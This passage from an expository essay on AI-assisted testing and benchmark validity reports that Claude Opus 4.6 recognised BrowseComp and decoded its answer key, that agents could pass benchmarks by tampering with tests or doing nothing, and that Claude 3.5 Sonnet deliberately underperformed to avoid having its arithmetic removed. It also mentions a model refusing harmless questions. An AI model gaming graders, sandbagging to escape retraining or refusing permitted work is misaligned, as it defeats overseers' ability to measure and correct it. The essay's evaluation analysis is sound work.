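If candidates who cannot do the human part of a task fall back on that strategy, *c* becomes the lower asymptote, or floor, in the three-parameter model. Guessing sets the floor on a multiple-choice item in the same way, but *c* can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A test with a 90% floor would need 19 times as many items as a test with no floor to be equally precise for a candidate whose ability matches the items' difficulty.

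Examiners usually need candidates' answers to estimate the parameter *c* for a multiple-choice item. They can estimate an AI floor in advance by running the cheap strategies themselves, with the same model that candidates will use. If the true floor is *c*, the chance that all of *n* independent runs fail is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest floor that the failures leave plausible:

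| Runs, all of which fail | Floor could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The examiner also has to check that a careful person can pass, since an item could have a floor of zero only because it is impossible.

A new model requires new estimates, because many items have a low floor only while the model tends to leave in a mistake that a careful person would remove. The next model may not make that mistake. Small changes to an item can also matter. Adding six facts to one task didn't change what a person had to do, but it cut the rate of such a mistake from 9 in 10 runs to 4 in 10 when the researchers pasted in everything at once. When they pasted in pieces, the mistake still appeared every time.

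Other items are safer because the AI cannot do a necessary part of the task. For example, the candidate may have to respond to information that arrives later, although somebody could relay each new message to the AI. Examiners can also switch the AI off and ask candidates about the work they just submitted. Peh and colleagues cite research by Lehtinen and others in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

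In October 2026 Peh and colleagues tested low-effort strategies in about 700 runs with a current commercial model. Many familiar ways of making a task harder did not stop the model. It got a multi-step calculation right in 5 of 5 runs and noticed conflicting figures in 10 of 10. Just pasting the task into the model was not enough to pass ten of the 16 questions, but only three of those ten held up in every condition against the strongest low-effort strategies the researchers could construct.

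In a later trial of the grading rules, one of 155 plain copies reached the passing standard. The copies covered 12 items, with only about 13 runs each, so even an item that no copy passed could have a true pass rate of about 20% for plain copies. The researchers had also revised items against the same model until the items passed the screening, and they work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. No real candidates took part, so it is still unknown how often people would use these strategies or how well they would work.

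### Skill with AI as the construct

Someone could object that an employer has no reason to subtract the AI's contribution. If an accountant will always have an AI at work, the accounts they produce with it matter more than those they could produce alone. A test that forbids AI would then underrepresent the construct.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer evidence that skill with AI is a separate ability. They analysed the answers of 667 people who worked on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Participants averaged 55.5% alone. Working with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points and with Llama by about 16, although Llama got only 39% right on its own.

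People's ability when working alone and their ability with AI correlated at 0.34, so the two shared about 12% of their variance. However, this estimate depends on how well the questions measured ability when working alone. Among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, for a shared variance of 41%. Riedl and Weidmann more cautiously claim that at least 38% of the variance in ability with AI is separate from ability when working alone, based on the upper end of the range for the second correlation (1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38).

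They also looked for something that predicts ability with AI but not ability alone, much as Campbell and Fiske would have advised. Language models rated how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings tended to perform better with AI, but the ratings had no clear relation to performance alone. This fits the idea of a separate social skill, but the difference between the two relations was only just distinguishable from zero. People who write clear messages for some other reason might also get high ratings.

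Here too, people could score well just by copying. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so somebody who copied all its answers would outscore the average person working alone. Copying does not explain all of the improvement, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. But in a second set of data, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and could not discuss it, people with advice did worse than people without it on every item that the AI got wrong. Participants also varied a good deal in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers readily looks skilled on a test with a reliable AI but could do badly with a less reliable one.

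The case for letting people use AI on a test is strongest when the test resembles the job, including the mistakes the AI makes. The score is then evidence of what the person produces with that AI, but it does not show that the person understands accounting. If the AI's errors are hard to spot, the employer will need somebody who does.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as running code, searching the web or changing a database. Evaluators check the results of those actions, because multiple-choice marking does not work for such tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for such tests. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity*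 means that the check gives a pass if and only if the agent has succeeded.

Their simplest example is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The benchmark grades these tasks by checking whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Such an agent scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

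Refusing an impossible request takes some knowledge of ticket rules, but an agent that does nothing also passes the check. An agent that scores 60% might have taken no action on any impossible request and completed only about 35% of the others. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would show this.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their makers reported results. The errors could be large:

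| Benchmark | What agents do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Programming jobs | An agent could score 100% without doing any |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting security flaws | One faulty check made scores about 33 points too high |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser section | Using websites | One agent's score 28 points too low, because websites had changed |

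The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could do by tampering with the tests, not what any model had done. In KernelBench, the tests were too narrow, so faulty code could pass without any attempt to cheat. A developer who finds one of these flaws still has to read the records of past runs to learn how much it affected published scores.

Running an agent that does nothing is an easy precaution that serves the same purpose as showing a model the options of a multiple-choice question without the question. Zhu and colleagues also recommend keeping the answers where agents cannot reach them, and investigating when agents do well on hard tasks but fail easy ones.

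### A model that recognised the test

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some answers have leaked into papers and blog posts, so a model may come across them while searching. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two cases in its tests where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and then found and decoded the answer key. Anthropic believed these were the first documented cases of their kind.

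These were two of 11 cases in which answers came from the benchmark's own materials, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. All 11 occurred when several copies of the model worked together. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that this was 0.87% of the questions, compared with 0.24% when one copy worked alone. One episode used about 40.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), 38 times the median.

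When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got eight right, so it could find most of the answers without the leaks. Its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. Like the retest in Chicago, the rerun measured performance without the outside help.

More cases like these would have been harder to correct. The evaluators could correct only the cases they found, and the improved search caught several that an earlier one had missed. A model would leave less evidence if it found an answer key and then wrote out a plausible search for each answer.

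### Scoring rules and shared exploits

Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the answers, but an agent could look for the scoring rule instead. Knowing that rule is not cheating in itself. Teachers often publish their marking schemes, and Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to write the penalty for errors into the question. But an agent that knows what a grader checks can satisfy the check and neglect the rest of the task. The benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined show how much a check can leave out.

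If agents can communicate, one that finds an exploit can pass it on, which also undermines the statistics. An evaluator who runs many agents usually treats each run as separate evidence. If the results of *n* runs correlate with each other at *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), they are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent runs. With 1,000 runs and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. A standard error that treats the runs as independent would then be about seven times too small.

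Jacob and Levitt found that cheating in one Chicago class was correlated with cheating in other classes at the same school. Teachers may have learned to cheat from each other, or a principal may have encouraged it.

### Comparing scores when some passes are false

Blind guessing gives every test-taker the same floor, but models can differ greatly in the share of tasks they pass by exploiting the grader. Suppose model A can do 60% of the tasks and never uses exploits, while model B can do 50% and passes 40% of the rest through exploits. Model A scores 60% and model B scores 70%. Model B ranks higher even though it can do fewer of the tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

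Reading the records of successful runs is the most direct way to estimate the share of false passes. If a model passes 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and an evaluator checks 50 of those passes at random and finds 5 false, the evaluator can estimate that about 40 of the 400 are false. That lowers the score from 80% to 72%. The estimate is rough and counts only the exploits the evaluator recognises. Repairing the grader and rerunning some tasks can catch others.

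Some exploits take considerable ability. To exploit BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 had to infer from the style of a question that it was probably in a test, identify the test and write a program to read the answers. That took impressive reasoning and programming, but BrowseComp is supposed to measure how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. Other exploits, such as doing nothing on τ-bench, take no ability, so an exploited score alone does not show that a model is clever.

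Cybersecurity tests are a harder case, because an agent that breaks into the grader's computer is using the kind of skill being tested. Discarding the run would throw away important evidence of what the agent can do. Evaluators should report the break-in separately, and score the agent on the assigned tasks by rerunning them in an environment where it can't reach the grader.

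## Changed questions and unsolved problems as tests of understanding

An agent with no access to the grader or the answer key can still get answers right by using a shortcut in the questions. To detect this, the evaluator needs questions on which the shortcut and the competence being tested lead to different answers. Pfungst used this method when he asked the horse Hans for sums that nobody present could check.

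Suppose an evaluator thinks a student is equally likely to understand a topic or to be using a particular shortcut. On ordinary questions, either student would be right 95% of the time, so even a hundred right answers would not change the odds. On a question where the shortcut usually fails, a student who understands might be right 90% of the time and a student using the shortcut 10%. One right answer then makes understanding nine times as likely as the shortcut, and two make it 81 times as likely. A wrong answer moves the odds just as far the other way. The method only tests for shortcuts the evaluator has thought of.

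### Sentences that share their words

Besides cue words, a model can use word overlap as a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first one. The shortcut fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

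McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using this shortcut. In MNLI, a standard training collection, 2,158 examples fitted it and only 261 contradicted it. To check, the researchers built HANS, a test with 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer on only half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions, such as assuming that any unbroken stretch of a sentence must be true. A model that does this will conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.

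Four models trained on MNLI did well on its ordinary test. On HANS, they scored nearly 100% where the shortcut works but mostly below 10% where it fails. Guessing would have given 50%, so they must have been following a rule. BERT, one of the four, got 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

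HANS is also harder for people. Paid online workers averaged 76% on it, while similar workers averaged 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so the shortcut does not explain their mistakes.

Two models with the same ordinary score can differ greatly on such a test. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT whose training differed only in random choices. Their accuracy on the pairs where shared words mislead ranged from 5% to 55%. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on the ordinary test and 9.5% on those pairs. Training designed to remove shortcuts raised its score on the pairs to 54.3%, about what guessing would give.

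Training on similar items works better, but it makes the test a weaker measure of understanding. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. When they left some types of pair out of the added data, BERT handled several of the missing types but scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence did imply the second. The added data still included many pairs in which a passive first sentence did not imply the second, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

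Newer models do better without such training. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. Even if it was right on every pair where the shortcut works, it must have got at least 64% of the others right, so it was not just checking for shared words. HANS may have been in its training data, since the test has been public since 2019.

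The items in other inference tests still contain many cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted every noun from such items. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool earlier models, the three kept only 23% to 26%. Like the tests that hide the question, this one measures how much the remaining words reveal about the answer. A model might not rely on those cues when it is given the whole sentence.

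### The false-belief test

The longest dispute over changed questions concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of it for children in 1983. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back.

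The right answer is the basket, although the marble is in the box. A child who cannot separate Sally's belief from the facts will say the box, so the story already tests whether the child can tell them apart. Children generally start to pass between the ages of four and six. In a second version, the child learns that a labelled container holds something unexpected and must predict what a newcomer will think is inside.

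A language model can take a shortcut that few children can, because its training data contains many such stories, and in nearly all of them the answer is the first hiding place or the word on the label.

Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares this to the level of a nine-year-old. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task included control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight stories right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. The 2024 result is stronger because a model that always named the first hiding place would fail the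 controls.

Kosinski argued that people had to accept either that models had a theory of mind or that the tests did not measure one. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected this choice because a test can be valid for people but not for machines. He made eight small changes to Kosinski's stories, each of which should have changed the answer. The last column gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the original answer, which was now wrong.

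| Story | Change | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" | The bag is clear plastic | 95% |
| | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| | A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out | Both containers are see-through | 94% |
| | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% |
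| | Mark phones John to tell him, and John believes him | 97% |
| | The question is about Mark | 99% |

The last change is the most damaging because it hardly makes the story more complicated. Mark moved the cat himself, so he knows where he put it. Ullman's wording is slightly confusing, though, because he also wrote that neither man knew what had happened while they were away.

GPT-3.5 did correctly favour popcorn when asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to find the clear bag. Ullman first reported a failure on this question too, but later traced it to an accidental extra space in his prompt.

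He argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should give it 99% for multiplication. The comparison is fair if the changed question needs only the ability under test. Long multiplication also requires keeping track of digits, so a pupil who drops one may still know how to multiply.

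### Whether the changed stories are harder

To find out which step was going wrong, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, took stories with a transparent container and spelled out one step at a time. With two options to choose from, GPT-4 started at 20%, well below chance:

| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
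| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She then recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She then visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She then recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that somebody who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. The control wordings support this conclusion, because a sentence of the same length about the label helped much less. But their successful wording includes the fact that the character recognises the ice cream, so a reader hardly needs to reason about beliefs. The step GPT-4 missed is also close to knowing that seeing leads to believing, which is arguably part of a theory of mind.

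Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that changed stories can add demands, such as reasoning about materials or following a longer text. They add that written stories contain hints that are absent from a scene. For example, mentioning a label on a clear bag seems to imply that the label matters.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people the same stories as the models. GPT-4 matched or beat people on ordinary false-belief stories. On Ullman's changed stories, people also did worse than on the ordinary ones, though still significantly better than the models. Ullman's changes were therefore not trivial, and the added difficulty explains part of the models' drop but not all of it.

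### Later false-belief results

Researchers can also choose stories because models fail them. Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move things, then searched for the ones hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9% of those right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. These results show that the models had weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate how often the models fail in general, because the stories were selected for difficulty.

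In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on a fixed set of 192 passages, half with true beliefs and half with false ones. The best model got 74.5% right and the average was 56.4%, close to chance, while 613 people got 82.7%. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The researchers did not test any of the leading commercial models.

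Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of two open models instead of adding more test stories. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They ran the models on pairs of stories that differed in one respect, copied a head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

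In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of heads in the middle layers responded to whether a character's belief still matched the world. A later group retrieved the old or the new location accordingly. Mostly the same heads did this for a photograph taken before the scene changed, and for a copied list in computer code that keeps its old values. Transplanting the signal from photograph stories into belief stories shifted the answers about as much as transplanting it from other belief stories did.

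This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut, since a memorised ending to the Sally story would not help with a Python list. It also suggests that much of the processing these models use for the test is not specific to reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open that some of it may be. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The models pass the test for the right reason if the construct is the ability to keep track of an outdated representation. But if the construct is a grasp of what beliefs are, the test may not require it.

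Models can rely less on remembered stories in a game, because the opponent reacts to the player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about the player to different depths. For the models, they replaced the three moves with meaningless letters. GPT-5 adjusted its play to each kind of opponent and did better than people. In a second game, in which an employee decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

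### Changing names, numbers and details

Changed questions are easier to produce in mathematics, because an author can replace the numbers in a word problem and calculate the new answer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, keeps the original solution methods, unlike GSM1k, which uses new problems. Most models did worse on average on these versions than on the originals, but the scores of the strongest models fell very little.

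Accuracy fell further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis picked on the last day are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between versions of the 100 problems, but much of that variation is luck. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 versions would typically be about 18 points apart, even if the names and numbers made no difference. The fall in the average score is better evidence, provided the new numbers are no harder to calculate with.

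The kiwi problem has its own weakness, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and a pupil might reasonably suppose that the author wants the small kiwis left out. The researchers gave the changed problems only to models, but Studdiford and Lupyan found that people are also affected by details that should make no difference. For example, anything north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around. People got 64% of such items right when the thing was a distant place, such as a city, and 58% when it was something nearby, such as a painting.

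Rewording can raise scores as well. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) put GSM8K problems into more familiar sentence forms, and a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.9%. The gain consists entirely of 57 wrong answers that were corrected after rewording. A second attempt at failed problems would have corrected some of them even without rewording, so the new wording probably explains only part of the gain.

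### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test that combines changed questions with repeated attempts. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout but require the same reasoning. More than half of the families use images.

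The authors kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The variants passed a similar filter with seven models. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often models fail everyday questions. The filter distorts the comparison between current models less, since 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the authors had finished collecting questions.

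Four people answered each original question without tools, and 80.3% of their answers to the 315 candidate questions were correct. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that had flaws. On the 136 originals that remained, 90.8% of the answers were correct, and the typical solving time was about a minute. Accuracy on these questions could not be below 75%, because at least three of the four people had solved each one.

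Each model answered every question six times. The authors then worked out what would happen if somebody drew four of those six runs at random. If *c* of the six were right,

chance that all four are right = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. If five runs were right, only 5 of those 15 choices avoid the wrong one, so the chance is one in three.

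| Right runs out of six | One run is right | At least one of four is right | All four are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |

For a whole family, the authors multiply the results for its four questions, so a model needs 16 right answers out of 16. A model that is wrong once in its 24 runs on a family gets 33% for that family. These are the results for seven of the 18 models:

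| Model | One run | All four runs on a question | All 16 runs on a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

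The last column isn't comparable with the 90.8% figure for people, who answered each original question once and never saw the variants. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better because they would remember their earlier answers, but nobody has measured this.

In almost every family, each of the 18 models was right at least once in 16 runs. Kelly and colleagues infer that leading models rarely fail for lack of capability. That measure is too lenient to support the inference, because a blind guesser choosing among four plausible answers would also succeed at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. About half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on each question were almost perfectly consistent across runs,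 so the 7.6 points it lost come mostly from about a dozen questions that it nearly always fails.

A better argument for their view is that failing one question barely predicted failing its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on whole families, close to the 77% expected if its failures were unrelated. A model that did not know how to do a kind of task would fail the whole family. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant and seldom missed the other three. Something about that variant was hard for models, although the authors had checked that it required the same reasoning as the others.

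About 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting partly overlapping objects. In 8%, the model answered a well-known version of the question and ignored the changed detail, much as GPT-3.5 had done with the bag of popcorn. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

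### Failures that hide competence

Failure on a changed question can be as misleading as success on an ordinary one. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 stories in which somebody says something hurtful without knowing the facts, and asked whether the speaker knew. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not contain enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it did very well. Llama 2 had seemed better than people on these stories, but follow-up tests suggested it tended to say the speaker did not know, whatever the story.

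Instructions can also make a difference of this size. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points with a plain prompt, far fewer than people did. When Sohail and colleagues told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 27.8, about the same as people. The instruction gave it no information about the opponent, so it must already have been able to play well. On Humanity's First Exam, turning down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than four points overall because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

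An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the model succeeds risks giving away the answers. The evaluator can check for this by trying the same adjustment on a test-taker known to lack the ability. If that test-taker also improves, the prompt was giving away answers.

Some AI models fail tests on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave models multiplication problems along with a document describing the consequences of a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when a high score was desirable. When, according to the document, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetical knowledge, the model got 34%.

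Psychologists who examine people claiming memory loss have a simple check for deliberate failure. They show the person a picture and later ask which of two pictures it was. Someone with no memory of the pictures should get about half of 50 such items right, and has only a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But a consistent mistake could produce the same score, as with the models that failed HANS, so the examiner needs to know whether the person had a reason to fail. A more direct check is to compare results when a high score has different consequences, as Apollo did.

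### Problems nobody had solved

All these tests use questions whose answers somebody already knows, and such answers can leak. An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, but evaluators have to check that it is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions had already been published, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution.

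There was no such doubt about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed a later 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

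Anybody could have guessed that the hypothesis was true, as most mathematicians had, but guessing a proof is far harder. If a guesser had a 99.9% chance of getting each line of the shorter version right, the chance of getting all 76,000 right would be about 1 in 10³³. A program can keep trying steps until the checker accepts them, but the accepted steps still have to lead to the theorem. Claude could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one, though it had read a great deal of the mathematics that a proof would draw on, as any mathematician has.

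A proof checker is still a grader, and somebody could exploit it. The most likely way would be to write a Lean statement that looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something easier to prove. Human readers therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. Those checks are short compared with reading 17 million lines. If the proof passes both Lean and these checks, the theorem is true and whoever produced the proof was able to prove it.

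Claude and Alpöge produced the proof together. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean checks the steps but doesn't record who thought of them. The result is firm evidence about the pair but weaker evidence about either one alone, as with a candidate who uses an AI at work. A record of their exchanges would help divide the credit, and so would giving Claude other open problems without a mathematician to guide it.

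Even if Claude had solved a problem alone, that would show the most it had managed but not how often it succeeds, because a researcher can try many problems, discard the failures and publish the one proof that passes. That is fair in mathematics, where one valid proof is enough, but someone who asks a model to count the boxes in a photograph of a warehouse needs the first answer to be right. In the month of the proof, Claude Fable 5.2, which may not be the version that found it, got all 16 answers right in only 62% of the families of simple questions about images.
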